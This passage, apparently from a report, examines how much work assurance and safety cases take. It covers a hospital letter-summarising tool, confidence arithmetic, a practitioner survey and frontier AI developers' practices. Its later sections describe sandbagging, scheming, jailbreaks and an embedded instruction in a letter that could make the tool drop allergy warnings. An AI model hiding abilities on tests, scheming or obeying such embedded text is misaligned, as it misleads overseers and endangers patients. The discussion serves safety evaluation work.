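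| Air traffic control | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The two reviewers found almost the same number of fallacies, but they agreed on only 8 of the 45. Part of the difference arose because reviewer A stopped marking the recurring inference in the aircraft-spacing case after the first few times. Counting that inference once leaves 31 distinct fallacies, of which A found 24, B found 12 and both found 5, so the overlap is still only about one in six. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a greater variety because A had more experience with logic and argument.

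The small overlap also suggests that both reviewers missed a good deal. B found 5 of the 24 fallacies that A found, or about 21%. If B found the same share of all the fallacies in the three cases, B's 12 imply a total of

$$\frac{24 \times 12}{5} \approx 58,$$

which would mean that 27 escaped both of them. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to find. Fallacies differ in how well they are hidden, which would make the true total higher. On the other hand, the reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a passage was ambiguous at all, and such a passage is not quite the same as a fault that one of them overlooked. The estimate is therefore very rough, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single reviewer.

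### AI needs two kinds of expertise

ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, found that an assurance case for an AI system needs people who understand both safety engineering and machine learning. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) presented a workshop with a proposal for using assurance cases for machines such as mobile robots in factories. The participants were experts from industry, accident insurers, and bodies responsible for workplace safety and technical standards.

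Conventional safety standards assign each safety function a Safety Integrity Level and list suitable precautions for each level. At the strictest level, a function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 uses. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of machine-learning models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after many of the usual precautions. Those figures are from 2022 and vary with the task, but even the lowest is ten times too high for the strictest level. The hospital's limit of 1 omission in 10,000 letters is at the edge of that level.

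A safety engineer knows what to do when a component cannot meet its target, such as adding an independent check or restricting where the machine operates. A data scientist knows how the error rate was measured and when it is likely to rise. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera must detect body heat through whatever a worker is wearing, but it could get excellent results in tests that included nobody in a thick winter coat. Noticing this requires knowing both what is in the test data and what people wear in the factory.

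Disagreement among auditors also came up at the workshop. Ideally, any two auditors would reach the same verdict on a case, but no objective criteria exist to ensure this. A checklist would demand less reasoning, and Adler and Klaes concede that it could be faster and cheaper. They prefer assurance cases because a checklist depends on assumptions its authors made about simpler machines.

### What frontier AI safety cases leave out

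Most people who have proposed safety cases for frontier AI come from AI research. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that these researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the practice. All three work at the University of York, where GSN began.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of safety cases for frontier AI. Safety engineers start a case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the work on frontier AI instead concerns whether a finished model is safe to release, and relies heavily on tests of what the model can or will do. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. AI developers make such decisions too. For example,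 they can remove information about dangerous weapons from the training data, or decide against a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can calculate much of how a wing will behave from its design, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a large AI model will do from how its developer trained it. Assurance cases for AI therefore have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer. But developers should still record why they made their choices, because the case is weaker without that record.

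Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI researchers identify hazards. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper shaped much of the later work, consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. A model with slightly wrong goals can do harm well below that level. Feakins and colleagues ask at what point such a flaw becomes a hazard, and who decides. A narrow scope can be a sensible way to keep a first case manageable, but only if the author states it and somebody else deals with the remaining harms.

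Some of their objections are about how the argument is constructed. One sketch in CAE notation links test evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. CAE allows this only when the reasoning is obvious, and here it is far from obvious, because a model might fail a test for many reasons other than a lack of ability.

Feakins and colleagues instead recommend the usual order of work in safety engineering. The developer first tries to eliminate a hazard, then reduces the risk from whatever it cannot eliminate, and finally records what remains. Their example is a model that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The training data are too large for the developer to remove every relevant document, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect,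 the developer adds another safeguard. A named person then accepts the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

They also draw a GSN argument that covers this danger and a second one, deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. The argument includes controls during development, at release and afterwards. It is an illustration based on published research, not on one developer's records, and it does not show that the approach would catch a danger that pre-release tests would miss.

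AI researchers had already raised some of these points. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss maintaining a case throughout a system's life, and a later paper by Hilton and colleagues includes steps for development and risk assessment. Feakins and colleagues read that later paper as treating arguments about a developer's culture as relevant only to less capable systems. They disagree, because they think a sound organisation matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. Another AI researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks safety cases have a bad effect on how people reason, and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. The York group replies that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

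The dispute fits the ExamAI workshop's finding. AI researchers know how to test a model but have less practice in finding hazards and tracking them through development, while safety engineers have the opposite strengths. Feakins and colleagues call for closer collaboration, which is more realistic than waiting for people who have mastered both fields.

Adler and Klaes describe people with a rich background in both safety assurance and data science as extremely rare, and report a shortage of skilled people in each field. Cheng and colleagues had earlier listed the scarcity of experienced staff among the main obstacles to assurance cases in conventional software. Neither group counted how many qualified people there are or how many the work would require, so the size of the shortage is unknown. The need for independent review makes the shortage worse, because a developer that hires most of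 the few people who know both fields may get a better case but have trouble finding anyone qualified to challenge it.

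## How does the strength of the evidence change the work?

Skilled authors and reviewers can find the weak points of a case, but they cannot make up for poor evidence. If a top claim depends on all of its subclaims, the case cannot support it more strongly than it supports the weakest of them. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists are only 70% sure that the checking program catches omissions in version 4's summaries. The letter tool might be good enough even if the program were poor, but the case would then give no reason to think so. The case therefore justifies at most 70% confidence in the top claim, and a clearer diagram or another level of subclaims would not raise that figure.

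The 70% is easy to confuse with the omission rate in the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and is right about such days 95% of the time. Sunshine is the prediction, and the 95% measures how far to trust it. In the hospital example, "at most 1 in 10,000" is the prediction, and the evidence determines how far to trust it.

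### How many letters must the hospital check?

Suppose the tool omits a warning with probability *p*, independently for each letter. The chance that it gets through *n* letters without an omission is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% confident that the rate is below a limit, the hospital needs a clean run so long that a tool exactly at the limit would manage it only 5% of the time:

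$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 letters with no omissions. If a pharmacist takes two minutes to compare a letter with its summary, the test takes 1,000 hours, or about 133 workdays of seven and a half hours. That is more than the 92 days it took to write the whole collider case.

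| Claimed limit | Letters needed, with no omissions | Hours of reading | Workdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 1,333 |

The last row is the most demanding end of the strictest safety level that Adler and Klaes describe for conventional machinery. The 2024 sketch of a frontier AI safety case sets a limit of one catastrophe in ten million years, which is far beyond the table's range. For that limit, the same formula would require 30 million years of use without a catastrophe.

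The hospital's 133 days are also a minimum. Only letters with an allergy warning count, so if one letter in ten has one, somebody must sort through 300,000 letters to find enough. A search for drug names would be faster, but it would tend to miss letters with unusual wording, which the tool may also handle badly. The calculation also treats the letters as independent. If half come from three clinics that use standard forms, the hospital has tested the tool on far fewer kinds of letter than you would expect from the total.

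Even a good tool can easily fail the test. One that omits 1 warning in 20,000 is twice as good as the limit requires, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 letters without an omission. To have a 90% chance, a tool would have to be about 28 times better than the limit. A single omission doesn't disprove the claim, but it raises the number of letters needed from 30,000 to about 47,000.

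The response that takes the least work is to claim less. Barrett and colleagues describe the choice between a strong claim that deserves little confidence and a weaker one that deserves more. The hospital could settle for 1 in 1,000, which takes 13 days of reading, and require doctors to open the original letter before they prescribe. It would then need evidence that doctors do open it.

### What weak evidence adds to a case

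The hospital could instead have the checking program read the 30,000 summaries. If the program catches a share *s* of the omissions, a run that finds none supports a limit of 3/(*s* × *n*) instead of 3/*n*. A program that catches only half of them would support a limit of 1 in 5,000.

The hospital therefore has to measure *s*, but a tool that meets its limit produces only about three omissions in 30,000 letters, too few to test the program on. The pharmacists could create more omissions by deleting warnings from good summaries. If the program caught all 59 of 59 such omissions, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of omissions of that kind. This might take a day or two, compared with 133 days for reading everything.

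Writing additional arguments takes up some of the saved labour. The case now needs a subclaim that the pharmacists' artificial omissions resemble real ones. That is doubtful, because deleting a sentence is different from turning "severe penicillin allergy" into "some past drug reactions", as the tool might do. The case also needs a subclaim that the program works as well on long or badly scanned letters as on clear ones. Each subclaim has its own evidence and defeaters.

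A second, independent source of evidence can also help. Suppose the automated test and a monthly check by ward pharmacists each have a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that the tool is good enough. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. Barrett and colleagues let an author claim this kind of gain if the author argues that the two sources rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. If the automated test and the pharmacists use the same incomplete list of drug names, a gap in that list could make both wrong.

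Weak evidence also gives reviewers more to object to. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how dealing with defeaters adds claims and evidence to a case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater on a form with more than 20 entries, including why it matters, how severe it is, who reviewed it and with what expertise, what would trigger it, how the team will monitor it, and what risk remains. Completing the form for all 105 defeaters in the collider case would require over 2,000 entries. Many would be only a word or two, but deciding what to write would take time, expertise and judgement.

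Under Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby propose, a doubt, or "defeater", leaves the claim it attacks and every claim above it unsupported until the team resolves the doubt or accepts the remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with doubts that are likely to prove justified, would do the most damage to the case and take little effort to investigate. If one of them is fatal, the team finds out before spending months on the rest.

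### How doubt accumulates

Even good evidence leaves some doubt, and a large case has many places for it. Suppose a top claim depends on ten subclaims, each of which deserves 95% confidence. If they are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

For the top claim to reach 95% confidence, each subclaim needs about 99.5%. At 99.5%, the hospital's test of a 1 in 10,000 limit takes about 53,000 clean letters instead of 30,000, and reading the 53,000 takes about 235 workdays.

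Multiplying the confidence in each subclaim is correct only if the subclaims are independent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, so ten subclaims with 5% doubt each leave at least 50% confidence. This minimum holds whether or not the subclaims are independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions. The maximum is 95%, reached when all ten subclaims would fail together or not at all. An author who wants to claim more than 50% therefore has to know how the subclaims are related.

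Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on part of a published safety case template for AI and cyberattacks. They examined the claim that, if criminals start using an AI system for a new kind of attack, the developer will notice and take the system offline within seven days. This claim depends on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises its safety case within five more days, and the developer shuts the system down within one more day. Each subclaim has evidence and a side claim about that evidence, and another side claim covers the split into three subclaims, which makes seven components in all.

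They first assumed that the evidence gives 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three subclaims, and that there are further doubts about the side claims. Multiplying the confidence levels gave 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts and subtracting them from 100% gave a result below zero, which they rounded up to zero. To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, they would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They consider this extremely difficult for any of the claims, and the seven-day claim is only a small part of the template.

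In this arithmetic, every added subclaim that carries any doubt lowers the score, so an author who writes down a hidden assumption gets a lower score than one who leaves it out. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the score by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make results hard to reproduce.

### How do practitioners decide that a case is good enough?

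Most of the people who write and review assurance cases don't calculate confidence. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, most often for cars, defence equipment, aircraft, railways or the oil, gas and mining industries. The participants had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Two analysts separately labelled the topics in each transcript, discussed their differences, and counted a topic for a participant only if both agreed that the participant had raised it.

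| Method or barrier | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Used review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Used defeaters | 12 |
| Used checklists | 9 |
| Used a numerical method on a real system | 2 |
| Named extra work as a barrier | 13 |
| Named inadequate guidance as a barrier | 12 |
| Named difficulty interpreting numerical results | 10 |
| Named subjectivity as a barrier | 9 |

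Review can range from correcting spelling to testing each step of the argument, and only five participants described the stricter kind. One of them worried that checking every step of a large case becomes labour-intensive, and thought the profession relies too heavily on peer review. Outside reviewers can still make a large difference. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

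The most striking result came from searching systematically for defeaters, which are doubts about a safety case. One participant's organisation had already written a safety case for each release of its product when it began this search. It found about 25 problems it had never noticed, and about 12 of them had no easy fix. Participants also complained that nobody can tell when to stop looking. Some conventional hazard analysis methods have rules for when the work is complete, but the search for defeaters has none, so the time it takes depends on the team's caution and resources.

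The 12 participants who found the guidance inadequate were talking about methods for judging a case, not writing one. Some could not follow the mathematics well enough to defend a method to others, and one wanted to know which of the many methods suits which situation. Another blamed technical standards that require a case but don't explain how to assess confidence in it. Someone without adequate guidance has to study the research literature, invent a procedure or rely on ordinary review.

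Like Cheng and colleagues, Diemert and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, so their sample did not include organisations that had rejected assurance cases. Nearly all the participants valued the work even though they found it burdensome. Seventeen said assessing confidence had helped their projects, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or at least recommended.

### Is a confidence figure worth the work?

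Thirteen of the 19 participants had a negative opinion of numerical methods. Eleven of those 13 knew about the methods but had never used one on a real system, so the negative opinions are mostly reasons for not trying the methods rather than accounts of them failing. One reason was the number of judgements an assessor has to make.

The method with the most inputs in the study uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Diemert and colleagues count four inputs for each piece of evidence and three for each claim above it. The collider case has 70 pieces of evidence and 146 claims, so the method would need

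$$4 \times 70 + 3 \times 146 = 718$$

numerical judgements. This treats every claim as having others or evidence below it, and ignores the defeaters. Elsewhere in the same paper, Diemert and colleagues describe two inputs for each piece of evidence, two for each link and two for each parent claim. That would come to 862 if the 216 claims and pieces of evidence formed a simple tree. A rival method based on Bayesian networks needs two inputs for each node, or 432.

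At five minutes each, 718 judgements would take about 60 hours, or eight workdays, which is substantial but much less than the 92 days of writing. A more serious concern is that the result may not be meaningful. Diemert and colleagues report that two critics of these methods, Graydon and Holloway, tried to reproduce published examples and mostly either failed or got implausible answers. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is ready.

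One of their tests replaced a single hazard with several smaller ones and gave each the same confidence as the original. They thought the result should stay the same because the system had not changed, but the result was different. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, repeated this kind of test on the Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer methods. With 90% confidence in each piece of evidence, one common setting of the Bayesian method gave 81% confidence for two hazards and 59% for five. Adding levels to the argument also lowered confidence. With a different setting, in which any one of several items is enough to support a claim, 50% confidence in the evidence grew to 97% over five levels.

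The test makes the arithmetic look a little worse than it is. If the hospital is 90% sure that the tool handles all allergy warnings well enough, it should be more than 90% sure about penicillin alone. Five independent drug groups at 98% each would bring the total back to about 90%. In practice, though, few people can tell whether they are 90% or 98% sure, and the method turns that small difference into a large one.

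Diemert's own method, Certus, replaces most of the numbers with phrases such as "very high belief". One of its standard rules gives a parent claim the lowest rating among the claims that support it, so five claims with very high belief support a parent with very high belief. This makes the result stable and easy to explain, but it hides the fact that doubts add up and ten small independent risks are worse than one.

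Barrett and colleagues are more favourable to probability estimates, even though their own results were discouraging. They argue that a developer can use estimates to see which doubts matter most and when further work would add little. They also found that producing the estimates can improve the case, because the assessor has to say exactly what each claim means. They prefer Assurance 2.0 partly because it requires the author to settle whether the reasoning is sound before anyone assigns a probability. Otherwise, someone could assign a high probability to an argument with a missing step.

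The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby would use probabilities mainly for less critical systems, and they advise caution about taking any single figure at face value. A team can reasonably use estimates to choose which doubt to investigate next, since that only requires a rough ranking. A score above a threshold is a much weaker reason to release a dangerous system. If the hospital wants a probability that a regulator can rely on, it should state an omission rate in the claim and measure that rate by counting letters.

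### Why is evidence about AI harder to get?

Counting failures works for the letter tool because the hospital knows what failure looks like and has a supply of realistic letters. For more general AI systems, often neither condition holds. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, apparently shortly before February 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues said that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI, because nobody yet knew how to argue robustly that such systems are safe. They did not know how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence or how far test results generalise.

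That statement is more than a year and a half old, and researchers may have made progress on some of these questions. But Lee and colleagues described similar difficulties in 2026. The first is that developers train a model on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, and discover many of its abilities only afterwards. A change in scale, further training or different instructions can alter what the model can do. Each newly discovered ability may be a new hazard that needs new claims and tests.

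The letter tool could have this kind of unexpected behaviour. A letter might include the sentence "please disregard the allergies listed below, as they belong to another patient". A doctor would want to check this, but a language model might ignore the allergies without checking. Nobody would have programmed the tool to do this, and 30,000 ordinary letters might not contain any such sentence.

A test can also miss an ability that the model has. Many safety cases for AI argue that a model cannot do some kind of harm, so they count failure at a difficult task as evidence of safety. But the model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few attempts. We can calculate how much this weakens the evidence with the measure from the first section of the hospital example, (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*). Here *p* is the chance that a harmless model fails the test, which we can take as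 1, and *q* is the chance that a dangerous one fails it.

| What happens when a dangerous model takes the test | *q* | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled testers draw out the ability 9 times in 10 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Less skilled testers draw it out half the time | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| The model recognises the test and hides the ability | 1 | 0 |

The values of *q* are invented, and *q* is the hardest part for developers to estimate. To measure it, a developer needs models known to have the dangerous ability, much as the pharmacists needed known omissions to test their program. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers also have a motive to choose tests that are less likely to reveal the ability.

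The last row describes what researchers call sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Buhl and colleagues listed whether future models might do this as an open question. The problem arises even without intent if a model can tell tests from normal use and behaves differently in each. Repeating the test 30,000 times would not help, because the formula 3/*n* covers bad luck in the choice of examples, not a difference between the test and daily use. The developer would need separate evidence that the model behaves the same way when it has no sign of being tested, and each new test for this would face the same doubt.

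For many tasks, people also disagree about the right answer. Lee and colleagues write that developers often have to compare an AI system with people or older software whose safety nobody has formally established, or rely on substitutes such as expert consensus. The hospital has this problem on a small scale. Suppose its two pharmacists disagree about 1 letter in 500, perhaps because one counts "felt sick on codeine" as an allergy and the other doesn't. In 30,000 letters, they would disagree about 60, while a tool exactly at the limit would omit only about three warnings. The hospital can't show that the tool meets the limit until the pharmacists agree on a definition and settle the disputed letters.

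A developer can't test a model on a kind of cyberattack that nobody has thought of yet, so the template that Barrett and colleagues studied relies on monitoring for new kinds of attack after release. They point out that if doubts remain about the monitoring, the developer has to assess how much harm an undetected attack might do, which again requires knowing what the attack is. They suggest arguing instead that the affected systems could withstand and recover from an attack. This may be more realistic, but much of the evidence would have to come from organisations that the AI developer doesn't control.

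### What must the hospital redo after an update?

An update to the model can undo much of this work. If the letter tool's supplier replaces version 4 with version 5, the hospital has to decide which evidence still applies.

| Part of the case | After the update |
|---|---|
| The definition of an allergy warning | Keep |
| The test letters, and the pharmacists' record of the warnings in them | Keep, as long as they still resemble the letters that arrive |
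| The check of the checking program | Repeat, because version 5 may phrase warnings differently |
| The test log | Repeat in full |
| The record of the version in use | Replace |
| Answers to defeaters | Reopen those that relied on how version 4 behaved |
| Independent review | Repeat for everything that changed, and for the top claim |

With monthly updates, reading 30,000 summaries by hand each time would take 1,600 workdays a year, which is full-time work for more than six people. A good checking program would reduce this to perhaps a few days of pharmacists' time per update. The work needed to keep the case valid depends heavily on how much of the testing the hospital has automated.

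Reusing the same letters also weakens the statistical evidence. A test with 95% confidence passes a tool exactly at the limit 5% of the time. If 12 versions were that poor and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 46%. If the supplier ever saw the hospital's letters, it might also adjust the tool to fit them. Over time, the hospital would have to collect new letters or demand a longer clean run.

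Evidence from daily use arrives too slowly to solve this. If 100 letters with allergy warnings reach the hospital each day, it takes 300 days to collect 30,000. With a new version every month, each version handles only about 3,000 letters. That supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 at best, even if somebody checks every summary. To claim a lower limit from ward data alone, the hospital would have to show that successive versions are similar enough to count together.

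To catch a change that the supplier has not announced, the hospital could run the same 500 letters through the tool every night and compare the summaries with the previous night's. If fixed settings normally produce identical summaries, different wording would be a strong sign that the model has changed. But 500 letters without an omission would only support a claim that the omission rate is below about 1 in 170, so the nightly run could warn of a change but not replace the full test. A contract that requires notice of changes, or lets the hospital stay on one version, would help more.

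A frontier developer controls its own updates, but still has to decide which evidence remains valid after each one. If it only adds a filter to the model's output, it can probably keep its results on what the model can do and repeat its safeguard tests. If it trains the model further or connects it to new tools, earlier evidence that the model lacked a dangerous ability may no longer apply.

Several researchers propose using software to update safety cases continuously. Lee and colleagues describe a system made up of a builder, a validator and a registry. The builder would import risk assessments, test results and monitoring data and update the case with each version. Regulators or accredited outsiders would use the validator to check that the case is complete and the evidence genuine. The registry would store the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes. Diemert's Certus lets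 an author make confidence in a claim depend on a live measurement. His method includes steps for setting limits, monitoring them and deciding how to respond.

For the hospital, such a system would need to link each piece of evidence to the software version it came from, and each claim to the evidence that supports it. It would also need automatic tests, reliable data from the wards, and a limit for each measurement beyond which a claim loses its support. Some organisations may already have much of the data. Viger and colleagues derived performance measures from the collider case, and CERN's engineers said they already tracked the same ones.

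Human review would be harder to speed up. The cyberattack template allows five days to revise the safety case after a new kind of attack appears, whereas the collider case took seven weeks to write and another two to review. A five-day revision is plausible if it affects only a few branches and people who know the case are available immediately. Software can detect that a measurement has crossed its limit, but somebody still has to judge whether the limit was right and whether doctors should stop using the tool that day.

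## How far do time and expertise limit adoption?

British law requires offshore oil companies to have a safety case for every platform. A company that can't find skilled people to write one must still submit a case, so a shortage of skill should show up as late, rejected or poor cases. AI developers have had more choice, and can skip the work if they find it too hard. Industries where safety cases are compulsory are therefore useful for testing whether time and expertise limit adoption.

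### Where the law requires a safety case

By the end of March 1995, HSE had raised nearly 600 problems with the cases that offshore companies had submitted. The companies had found people to write the cases, but some of the problems probably came from inexperience, because the duty was new. HSE could also object to a case because the platform itself was badly protected, and the total does not separate those objections from objections to the writing.

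Reviewers can be the bottleneck even when there are enough authors. The housing ministry estimates 1 to 30 hours for each high-rise inspection, which is repeated every five years. For every 1,000 buildings, that is 200 to 6,000 hours a year, or between a tenth of one inspector's time and the full time of about three inspectors. If a regulator hired for the low estimate but inspections took as long as the high one, a long queue would soon form. Even landlords with excellent cases would have to wait, and training more authors would not shorten the queue.

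The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took years and still missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Making safety cases compulsory can therefore achieve full formal adoption while a shortage of skill leaves the cases themselves flawed.

Some products may also never reach these industries because of the work an assurance case requires. For example, the supplier of a useful hospital app might decide not to sell it to the National Health Service because it can't afford to write the required clinical safety case. No regulator would count that decision as a delay or a rejection, since the supplier never applied.

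Even so, the offshore experience suggests that a legal duty can overcome a shortage of authors, since managers complained about the paperwork but did it anyway. Whether a law would work as well for frontier AI depends on what developers lack. Oil companies already knew how to build a fire wall, so they could pay for safety measures and then document them. If AI developers mainly lack authors, a law should produce cases of uneven quality that improve with practice. If they lack a reliable way to make their systems safe, it would produce either very few approvals or many unconvincing documents.

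### What AI developers do now

OpenAI made several public moves towards safety cases in the autumn of 2026. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* contains an older and looser rule, under which the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the rule also covers development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. They have wide discretion in judging whether the risks have been "sufficiently" minimized.

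By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

OpenAI then set a higher aim in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complex, unplanned behaviour.

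The procedure has a good deal in common with the one in older industries. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes the steps:

1. The documentation covers how the team trains the model to behave as intended, how it confines the model, and how it monitors the model during the run.
2. A colleague writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
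3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result. Each of them can veto the run.
4. Auditors get enough access to check that the argument is valid.
5. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company puts into action a plan for pausing every affected run.

The dissent is in effect a search for defeaters, and it takes more of the scarce expertise because the colleague has to know the system well enough to attack the argument. The people with vetoes work for a company that wants the model finished, so the outside auditors are important. The guidelines are also narrow. The Indian Express points out that they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

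In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi thought that fully implementing the list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubted that all the items together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI said it already used safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, lists them among the company's new processes, along with a demand for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases.

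This is adoption of a kind, but it is weak evidence of how much work it takes to write a safety case. The slower pace is due to the whole set of requirements, and gathering better evidence or correcting a model could easily take longer than writing the argument. A company is also unlikely to have gone from treating nuclear standards as a distant aspiration to meeting them in seven weeks, so the November safety cases are more plausibly the early kind that OpenAI outlined in September.

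Anthropic and Google DeepMind had earlier said they would need safety cases once their models reached certain levels of risk, and both had started practice runs. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of possible arguments and warned that a full case "could easily be hundreds of pages long". More recently, the company has talked about risk assessments, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes how it has begun to assess risks when it trains models and uses them internally.

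A large developer can find a lot of labour when it wants to. According to the same report, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to join them. A hundred people working for six weeks supply 3,000 workdays, over 30 times what the collider case took. These employees are not writing an assurance case, and few of them may know how, but a company that can reassign so many people could also train a few to write one.

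### Could developers write these cases today?

The AI researcher Joshua Clymer thinks that developers could write comprehensive safety cases now but don't publish them because doing so is "more work than it's worth". Of the researchers who have commented, he comes closest to blaming the labour itself for limited adoption.

His example is the risk that a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon. A developer might show that skilled contractors spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards and rarely succeeded. Criminals could still buy working jailbreaks, so the developer would also watch the black markets where people trade them. If it could show that jailbreaks were rare, or that it fixed each weakness before anyone could do much with it, it would have a reasonable argument for safety.

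Whether a safety case is "more work than it's worth" depends as much on its value as on the work it takes. Clymer says that someone who wants to advance safety cases should join an AI company and help write them, but adds that the same person would probably do more good by researching how to align or control AI. Many of the people who understand a model well enough to write its safety case could also be making it safer, so time spent on the case is time taken from that research.

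Buhl and colleagues were more reserved about what developers can do. In 2024 they considered rudimentary safety cases feasible on the basis of companies' existing safety policies, but expected that cases for future systems would need significant research breakthroughs. They also described work that falls to governments, which developers can't take care of by hiring better safety case writers. Governments need to set up a body that can receive confidential cases securely, give it staff who can judge them, and find a role for outside experts.

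Some outside review now exists without such a body. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has an agreement with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR, for example, will examine both alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These evaluators could become capable reviewers of safety cases, but they currently test particular models and safeguards, and OpenAI chose them itself.

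Ryan Greenblatt is the most pessimistic of the three about the cases that would matter most. If, within four years, a company builds an AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, he gives the company less than a 20% chance of producing a "high-assurance" case. Such a case would put the company's total lifetime contribution to existential risk at no more than about 0.25%.

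Part of his reasoning concerns scheming, which means that a model secretly works against its developer while appearing to cooperate. Suppose every test comes out well and brings the probability of scheming down to 3%, which Greenblatt considers an optimistic outcome. The developer then needs safeguards good enough to prevent disaster in 11 out of 12 cases where the model is in fact scheming, because

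$$3\% \times \tfrac{1}{12} = 0.25\%.$$

Greenblatt sees about a one in four chance that even a fourfold reduction can't be achieved without an intolerable burden. That reduction would leave 0.75%, which is still three times his limit. The developer would also have to protect the model against theft by the most capable governments, and he expects that no company will do this in time.

He allows for AI systems doing some of the research. On optimistic assumptions, they might add the equivalent of six years of work before the more powerful AI arrives. But five of those years would come from systems that are already very capable, and the developer would first need good grounds to trust them not to sabotage the research.

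All these percentages are personal judgements, and someone who starts out thinking scheming unlikely would get very different results. The disagreement with Clymer is also smaller than it looks, because he does not expect high assurance against extinction from vastly superhuman AI within five years either. He does think a developer with a couple of years for careful research might become more than 90% confident. His optimism about writing cases today concerns present systems and more limited dangers, where labour may well be a large part of the problem. More skilled authors would not solve the problem for the systems that worry Greenblatt, because they would not know what to write.

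### Why some researchers prefer risk reports

For the near future, Clymer and Greenblatt both favour risk reports, which don't have to show that the system is safe enough. Clymer expects a report to take less work than a safety case and meet less political resistance, particularly in the United States, where he thinks safety cases have a reputation for slow and heavy regulation. He would even avoid the term "safety case" and use "risk assessment" instead.

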